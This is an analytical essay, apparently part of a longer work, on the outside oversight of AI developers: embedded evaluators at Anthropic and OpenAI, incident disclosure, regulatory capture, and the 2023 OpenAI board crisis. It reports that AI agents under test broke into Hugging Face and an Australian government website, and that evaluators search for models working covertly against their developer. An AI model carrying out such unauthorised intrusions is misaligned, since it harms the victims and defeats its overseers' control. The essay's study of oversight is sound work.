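In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These evaluators are the closest thing AI has had to an adviser who lives on the client's base.

Anthropic was the first developer to grant this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

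METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can insist on removing information in a few categories fixed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Few other evaluators have this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

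OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves four organisations. METR examines misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Apollo looks for signs that models work covertly against their developer. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, the shortest of the four assessments.

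Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the best-documented terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Their access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold evidence for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

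The rule on conversations is stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo has to find the gap in the records it is allowed to see. Failing that, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It is reasonable to check remarks that may be mistaken, but when Apollo can't do so independently, the rule lets the company under examination decide whether they can be published.

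Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, agrees. She points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

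A list of approved contacts matters more if other employees are afraid to approach the evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. That fear could reduce what evaluators learn, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

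The table compares the four arrangements. "Unclear" means that the companies' public descriptions don't settle the point.

| | Auditor under the accord | Reviewer under Anthropic's policy | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear | Unclear, though OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
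| What the outsider sees | Not specified in detail | A nearly complete risk report | Most of what an internal risk assessor sees | Agreed models, records and staff |
| What it can publish | Not specified | Its full opinion, without confidential details | Its findings, with removals in fixed categories | Its conclusions, with limits on the evidence |
| Who can stop a release | The company | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

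Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture seems to fail that test because of the joint business group.

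Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic. He says large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established practice, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A bank examiner also works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

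That difference lowers q in the earlier inequality, because the patron, not just the evaluator, has to notice a refusal. If an embedded evaluator notices 80 per cent of a developer's broken commitments but can publish convincing evidence of only half of those, q for everyone else is 0.4. For a government that never reads the reports, q is close to zero.

### Two incidents as tests

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, both from August, allow a rough timeline:

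| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish reports |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own software was the source. Theories of hidden action normally assume that the agent knows what it has done, as an Iraqi commander knew which of his soldiers existed only on paper, but this action was hidden from OpenAI too. Evaluators inside the company might not have learned of the attack any sooner, because they would have relied on the same monitoring.

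Once they had access, however, the outside investigators established things that nobody could have found by testing a finished model. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This is good evidence that outsiders can reconstruct an event in detail if a developer lets them, but weaker evidence that a developer will let them when it has a choice. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could gain little by keeping quiet, and an independent account might help restore trust.

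An intrusion into an Australian government website is a harder test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists it among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government had no evaluator inside OpenAI and may have depended on the company to tell it about the intrusion. Any delay in telling Australia would have kept officials from checking for damage, warning the site's users, or asking whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

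Judging OpenAI's conduct requires the date it first knew and the date it told the Australian authorities. A short gap might reflect the time needed to confirm the facts. A gap of many weeks would be hard to excuse, especially if OpenAI had already told its own board or American officials. The reporting laws described earlier might not have helped. California's 15-day deadline, for example, applies to telling Californian authorities, so a company could meet it without contacting a victim abroad.

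These two cases may also be a small part of the total. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is one side's claim, and OpenAI may dispute the number and the description. But a court can order a company to hand over its records, including messages between employees, which the evaluators at OpenAI can't read. If the case goes that far, it may reveal more than the voluntary arrangements do.

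The AI evidence so far suggests that both sides of the academic dispute are partly right, but about different stages. Before the summer of 2026, outsiders mostly lacked the access they needed, as Biddle and his colleagues would expect. METR's team at Anthropic may now be closer to the position of Metz's advisers. If so, the question at Anthropic will increasingly be whether anyone acts on the reports. Most governments, and most of the evaluators at OpenAI, still lack the access they need.

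### How to find out what outsiders miss

A favourable report from an embedded evaluator is hard to interpret, since the company may be safe or the evaluator may have missed something. Two evaluators could estimate how much was missed by separately searching the same records for the same kinds of failure and counting the failures they both found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

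If the first finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and m failures appear on both lists, then the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If only three were in common, the estimate would be 100, and the teams would have missed about two-thirds of the failures. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Well-hidden failures violate the second assumption and make the estimate too low. The method also can't count failures that are missing from the records.

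OpenAI already has several evaluators on site, so it could let two of them search the same training run. It could also plant a few harmless, invented failures in the records without telling the evaluators, and publish how many they found.

Disclosure is easier to measure. For every serious incident, a developer could publish the dates when it happened, when the company detected it, and when the company told the victim, the regulator and the public. An embedded evaluator could check those dates against the logs. After ten or twenty incidents, outsiders would know how quickly each developer reports them, and whether it reports more slowly when nobody else has noticed.

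Apollo's two reports on OpenAI should provide an early result, because they are meant to state which questions Apollo couldn't assess. The most informative outcome would be a serious finding that OpenAI disputes, published before the model's release with enough evidence for readers to judge it. If the reports contain no such finding, the next thing to look for will be how often OpenAI declined to confirm what its employees had said.

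## Whether patrons use their leverage or are captured by the partner

A patron may not use its leverage even when it knows what its client is doing and has something to withhold. The client may have captured the patron, which now serves the client's interests instead of its own stated goals. But a patron can also leave its leverage unused for reasons that have little to do with the client, as seems to have happened in Iraq.

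### The US Army in Iraq

Metz wanted to know why American advisers so rarely put conditions on their help to the Iraqi army between 2003 and 2011. Minutes often mention "pressure" without making clear whether the adviser hinted or threatened, so she interviewed people who had been involved, including American generals, their staff and 22 advisers who had lived with Iraqi units. She also travelled to Jordan and Iraq to speak with retired Iraqi generals, and read 317 oral histories by former advisers.

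Almost all the advisers relied on teaching and persuasion alone, and the nine generals who held the two senior commands rarely went beyond these methods either. George Casey, the overall commander from 2004 to 2006, met Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki three times a week and tried to convince him that competent Sunni officers and a proper chain of command would protect him better than loyalists would, but Maliki was unmoved. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, asked Casey to press harder. Casey refused because he saw his job as advising the leader of a sovereign country.

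David Petraeus was the main exception. While Petraeus was in charge of training, the interim prime minister, Iyad Allawi, wanted to put Iraq's elite counter-terrorism force under his personal control. Petraeus threatened to cut off the force's funding, and Allawi gave up the idea. As overall commander in 2007 and 2008, Petraeus refused to pay for rebuilding police commando brigades until the government removed commanders he considered corrupt or incompetent, and it removed many of the worst. His successors went back to persuasion and achieved little.

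Metz argues that the US Army relied on persuasion because it suited the army. Suppose an adviser threatens to stop training a brigade until its commander strikes the ghost soldiers off the payroll. If the commander refuses, the US Army has to suspend its own programme, its count of trained soldiers stops rising, and a journalist may write about a rift between allies. Congress or the White House might then ask questions. The army avoids these problems if the adviser only tries to persuade the commander, even if the attempt fails.

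The army therefore taught its advisers that friendship worked and threats backfired. The advisers read T. E. Lawrence and practised at mock dinners with interpreters and Iraqi food. Yet the army sent most of them home after about nine months in Iraq, which was at odds with a strategy based on friendship. One adviser recalled that he could report on a form that Shia militias controlled the local forces and attacked civilians, but he still had to rate those forces green because they had enough men.

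Biddle, Macdonald and Baker instead attribute Petraeus's success to the surge of 2007, when extra American troops made it easier to see what Iraqi units were doing and made Iraq more dependent on American help. Metz replies that Petraeus used conditions before the surge, when Casey, his superior, had at least as much information and leverage as he did. She also argues that Maliki was easy to threaten because he feared the Americans might help his rivals stage a coup and, after losing the 2010 election, he needed American support to stay in office. American commanders kept assuring him of their commitment instead of threatening him.

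Darnton and Metz (2023) debated Metz's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. The Iraqi evidence leaves room for disagreement. Metz's two clearest successes both come from one general, who chose his own disputes, and both concerned units that relied on American money. A threat might have worked less well in a dispute over the loyalty of the whole officer corps, which Maliki seems to have considered a matter of survival.

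Motives are also hard to establish. Casey's deference to a sovereign government suited both the army and a president who wanted Iraq to look sovereign. The army presumably cared about its independence in Korea too, yet it readily used conditions there. Metz's 2021 dissertation, also called *The Cult of the Persuasive*, covers Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and traces the army's attachment to persuasion to Vietnam, where it escaped civilian control of its advisory work. Civilian supervision is therefore an important part of her explanation. An army that would rather avoid confrontation may still confront its client if its own government insists.

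DAWN's *No Strings Attached*, an essay on American aid to the Middle East, offers a simpler explanation. It argues that supporters of conditions imagine leverage that does not exist, and that successive administrations have used aid to reward loyalty, never to improve a government's conduct. That may be true of some allies, but it doesn't explain Iraq, where Washington had a strong interest in reforming the army because American troops could go home only when it could fight.

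Metz's account shows how a patron can become ineffective without anyone bribing or deceiving it. A government institute that tests AI models voluntarily submitted by developers needs to show its ministers that it is busy, and it can do this by counting the models it has tested. A public quarrel with a developer might leave it with fewer models to test, so even completely honest staff could prefer to raise problems privately. There is no public evidence that the British or American institute has softened a finding for this reason, but both have the incentive. A legal right to demand access to models would reduce it.

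### How a weaker partner gains influence

*The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, is the classic account of clients influencing their patrons. Keohane asked how countries that depended on the United States so often got what they wanted from it. Part of his answer was that a small ally concentrates on the few issues it cares about most, while the United States has to divide its attention across the world. American leaders also tended to see every ally as necessary to the contest with communism, which made each one harder to refuse.

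He described three levels on which these allies worked. They negotiated with the American government as a whole. They also dealt with individual agencies, so a country that hosted a military base, such as Spain, could expect the Pentagon to take its side in Washington. And they appealed to interest groups and the American public. Fifty years later, James updated this list in *Influencing the United States*, dividing the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (including through diaspora communities) and building political and institutional bonds.

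Together with Metz's evidence, this suggests five ways a developer might capture its patron. The patron may come to depend on the developer's success for its reputation, or on the developer for most of its information. Staff may move between the two. The developer may lobby within the patron's own political system, or it may threaten to fail or leave.

### Governments that want their developers to win

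In January 2025, President Trump stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI data centres. Because he backed the plan publicly, it will embarrass him if OpenAI stumbles. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its testing institute, made it industry's main point of contact for testing, and told it to guard against foreign rules that would burden American companies.

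The administration's support for American AI companies was consistent with its stated goals, though a safety advocate might call it capture. The administration openly wanted these companies to lead in AI and had never promised to put safety first. It would be more useful for an advocate to ask whether the government was ever a patron of safety.

The government is also committed mainly to the industry as a whole, so it can punish one developer, as it did Anthropic, while promoting the others. This would be harder for a country with a single leading developer. France, for example, has only Mistral at anything like the same level. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who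 had been France's digital minister until 2022. The final Act still included binding duties for these developers, so any influence Mistral had on the French government was not enough to prevent them.

### What evaluators need from developers

In 2022, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a document arguing that general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 model should not automatically count as high-risk. Time magazine published the document the following year and noted that the draft had moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. The officials may have found the argument convincing on its merits, since the same model can write a birthday card or screen job applicants. But few people outside the developers could have told them how such models worked, so they had little way to test it.

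Evaluators were supposed to provide an independent view, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and credits for using them. Access can influence evaluators much as payment does, because without it they may have little to publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that no other report on its website had required such approval. The disclosure reflects well on METR, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without this requirement.

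METR's later agreement with Anthropic removed that veto, so an evaluator can depend on a developer for access without giving it control over publication. An evaluator with a strong reputation can bargain, because a developer gains less from a favourable report if everyone knows the developer approved the wording. A commercial auditor with many competitors is in a weaker position. The 2026 White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may find fewer clients.

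Charitable money doesn't fully solve the problem, since some of it comes from developers' shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and several of them have long been interested in AI safety. If they fund evaluators or advocacy groups, those organisations will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. Even if no founder interferes, an organisation that expects a large gift may hesitate to call for a long halt to its donor's business. It could reduce the temptation to hold back by taking the money through an independent foundation, in a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the share price.

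### People who change sides

Paul Christiano's career shows how close these organisations are. He worked on safety at OpenAI, left to found the research centre whose evaluation team became METR, and in 2024 became head of safety at the American AI institute. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up Britain's institute, became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. He said he would give his pay to charity, and the body that reviews former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the government for the companies.

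An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who came from a developer may share its assumptions without noticing. Neither concern fits Christiano well, because he had been warning about catastrophic risk for years before he worked for the government. A testing institute that refused to hire anyone from a developer would also struggle to find people who understood advanced models.

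The direction of influence is also uncertain. Karnofsky went from a funder that had a seat on OpenAI's board to a job at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite that removed the pause. The company may have changed his mind, or he may always have thought a pause by one company was a bad idea. A patron can't settle such questions by studying people's characters, but it can require a waiting period between jobs and keep officials out of decisions about a recent or likely future employer.

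### Money in politics

Developers can also try to change who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally with his wife. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees and had put about $65 million into them by February 2026.

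Anthropic funded the other side that month, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, so together it and Meta's committees had about nine times as much as Anthropic had given.

The small allies Keohane described lobbied on particular issues that most Americans ignored, and AI companies may have a similar advantage. A legislator will probably lose no votes for weakening a reporting rule, but may face a lot of hostile advertising for offending a group with $125 million. The group can therefore influence legislators without spending any money on them.

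Still, the industry's political spending has not won it everything it wanted. Several developers and investors wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December the president signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state laws in court, but an order can't override those laws as an Act of Congress could. Rival developers also sometimes spend money on competing political goals, so a legislator at odds with one can seek support from another.

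For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might get regulation that served the industry at the public's expense. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. These are the opinions of a small group, so they can't show how much capture has occurred. They suggest that counting donations will miss a good deal of it, since a developer that gets officials to spend a year discussing foreign competition may never need to argue against a safety rule.

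### The threat to leave

Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that American officials worry so much about allies buying Chinese, Russian or Iranian arms that allies can resist conditions by threatening to do so. An article published by DAWN adds that Middle Eastern governments wildly overestimate their own value to Washington and treat American aid as their due. American officials' fear of losing these allies gives them reason to think they are indispensable.

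Developers make similar threats. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, after European politicians objected. OpenAI would have given up hundreds of millions of potential customers by leaving, so the threat was not very believable. Warnings that strict rules will let China win are harder to dismiss because nobody can easily test them, and a government that fears China may not want to try.

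The most dramatic threat came from within OpenAI and was directed at its own board. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's directors owed their duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive, which no government or outside funder could do. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner.

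On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory and would welcome their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in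 the dismissal.

By the end of Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

The board's legal power turned out to be of little use. Most of OpenAI's value lay in what its employees knew, and they could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the same people built the same kind of AI for an employer with no such board. In Elias's terms, the board needed its client and could not act alone.

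The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Others were loyal to him or angry that nobody would explain the decision. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so some might have stayed if the board had held out. A board that had prepared its case, warned Microsoft and given the staff real evidence might have done better. The episode is strong evidence that staff can defeat an overseer, but it doesn't prove they always will.

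It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the directors, including about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board had a hidden action problem as well as a staff it needed to keep.

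### Control after the crisis

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

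The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied before the change went ahead, and they used that leverage. Under the terms they obtained, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and stop a release. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

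This is an improvement in one respect. Two public officials can now object if OpenAI ignores the terms, whereas in 2023 nobody outside the company was in a position to support the board. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overseeing their own decisions. Employees are also as free to leave as before.

The Foundation also has more to lose. OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion, which made the Foundation's 26 per cent stake worth $130 billion, and the Foundation plans to spend this wealth on causes such as curing diseases. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper. Its directors could sincerely believe that a quick release would do more good than a slow one. The overseer's charitable goals therefore give it the same financial interest as the company it oversees, which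 is one of the more subtle routes to capture.

### When the government attacks the safeguard

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was almost the reverse of capture. The government used a great deal of leverage to remove limits that the developer had set for itself.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or weapons with no human involvement, and that the law already covered both. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive, and the armed forces can't easily plan around a supplier that might object to an operation. Amodei replied that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government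 can legally buy.

The two sides could not agree, and the government punished the company at the end of February. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Altman said the agreement respected similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics replied that limits tied to existing law would prohibit little that was not already illegal, and OpenAI soon revised the wording on surveillance.

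Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply chain designation while it considered the case. Anthropic had kept its limits, but the Pentagon had obtained similar technology elsewhere.

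This government's actions show a risk of giving governments more leverage over developers. A government that can withhold contracts or label a supplier dangerous can use that power to demand the removal of a safeguard just as easily as to demand the safeguard itself. A law that sets out which safeguards the government may require carries less of this risk than a general power to punish. The California ruling suggests that courts can also provide some protection.

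The case also complicates the idea of capture. A safety advocate who thinks of the government as a patron and Anthropic as a client would have expected government pressure to make the company more cautious. On these two issues, the company was more cautious than the government, so a completely independent government would have made things worse from the advocate's point of view.

### The developers' case

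Developers object that critics see capture wherever a government agrees with a developer. They can point out that Anthropic endorsed California's SB-53 before the governor signed it in September 2025, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of New York's RAISE Act when it became law that December. Both companies have since proposed federal rules that would restrict them more than either state's law does. Developers also know which tests are possible and how long they take, so a legislature that refused to consult them would write worse laws.

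This is a reasonable defence, but its strength depends on which laws they supported. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms and required outside audits. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Its replacement, SB 53, has no such liability and doesn't require audits.

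New York's law changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the penalties by 90 per cent and dropped the ban, bringing the law closer to California's.

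Developers have tended to support laws once the most expensive provisions were gone. Their support is still some evidence that they accept regulation, because a company that wanted none would have kept opposing the weaker versions, as some investors did. Their federal proposals will be a better test. If a bill containing the expensive provisions reaches a vote, it will be easy to see whether OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for it or start objecting to the details.

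### Telling capture from honest agreement

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture far too easily. They think an accuser should explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the shift.

New York's law meets parts of this standard. The legislature had already voted for a stricter version, developers had lobbied for changes, and the changes favoured them. But Hochul also wanted to match California so that companies would not face two sets of rules. The law also kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, which a governor who was simply doing what developers wanted would probably have given up. The episode looks more like a compromise made under pressure than complete capture.

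One useful test is whether the patron applies its reasons consistently. An official who cares about uniform rules should also support raising a weak state's standards to match a strict state's. If the official mentions uniformity only when it would lower a standard, uniformity is probably an excuse.

The timing of a patron's change of mind can also help show its cause. A regulator that drops a testing requirement because a new study found the test unreliable can publish the study and propose a better test. If it instead drops the requirement a week after a developer threatens to move its data centres, and offers no new evidence, the threat is the more likely cause.

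It also helps to check whether people who gain nothing by agreeing with the developer still agree with it. If academics without industry funding, foreign regulators and a rival company that would benefit from a stricter rule all think the rule is unworkable, the patron is probably right to abandon it. Agreement among experts whom the developer funds or employs is much weaker evidence, however sincere they are.

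A patron can make itself easier to judge by writing down in advance what would lead it to say no. A testing institute, for instance, could publish which test results would lead it to advise against a release. If a model then produced those results and the institute still approved it, the institute would have to explain what had changed. Without such a statement, even its own staff might struggle to tell whether they had agreed with the developer or given in.
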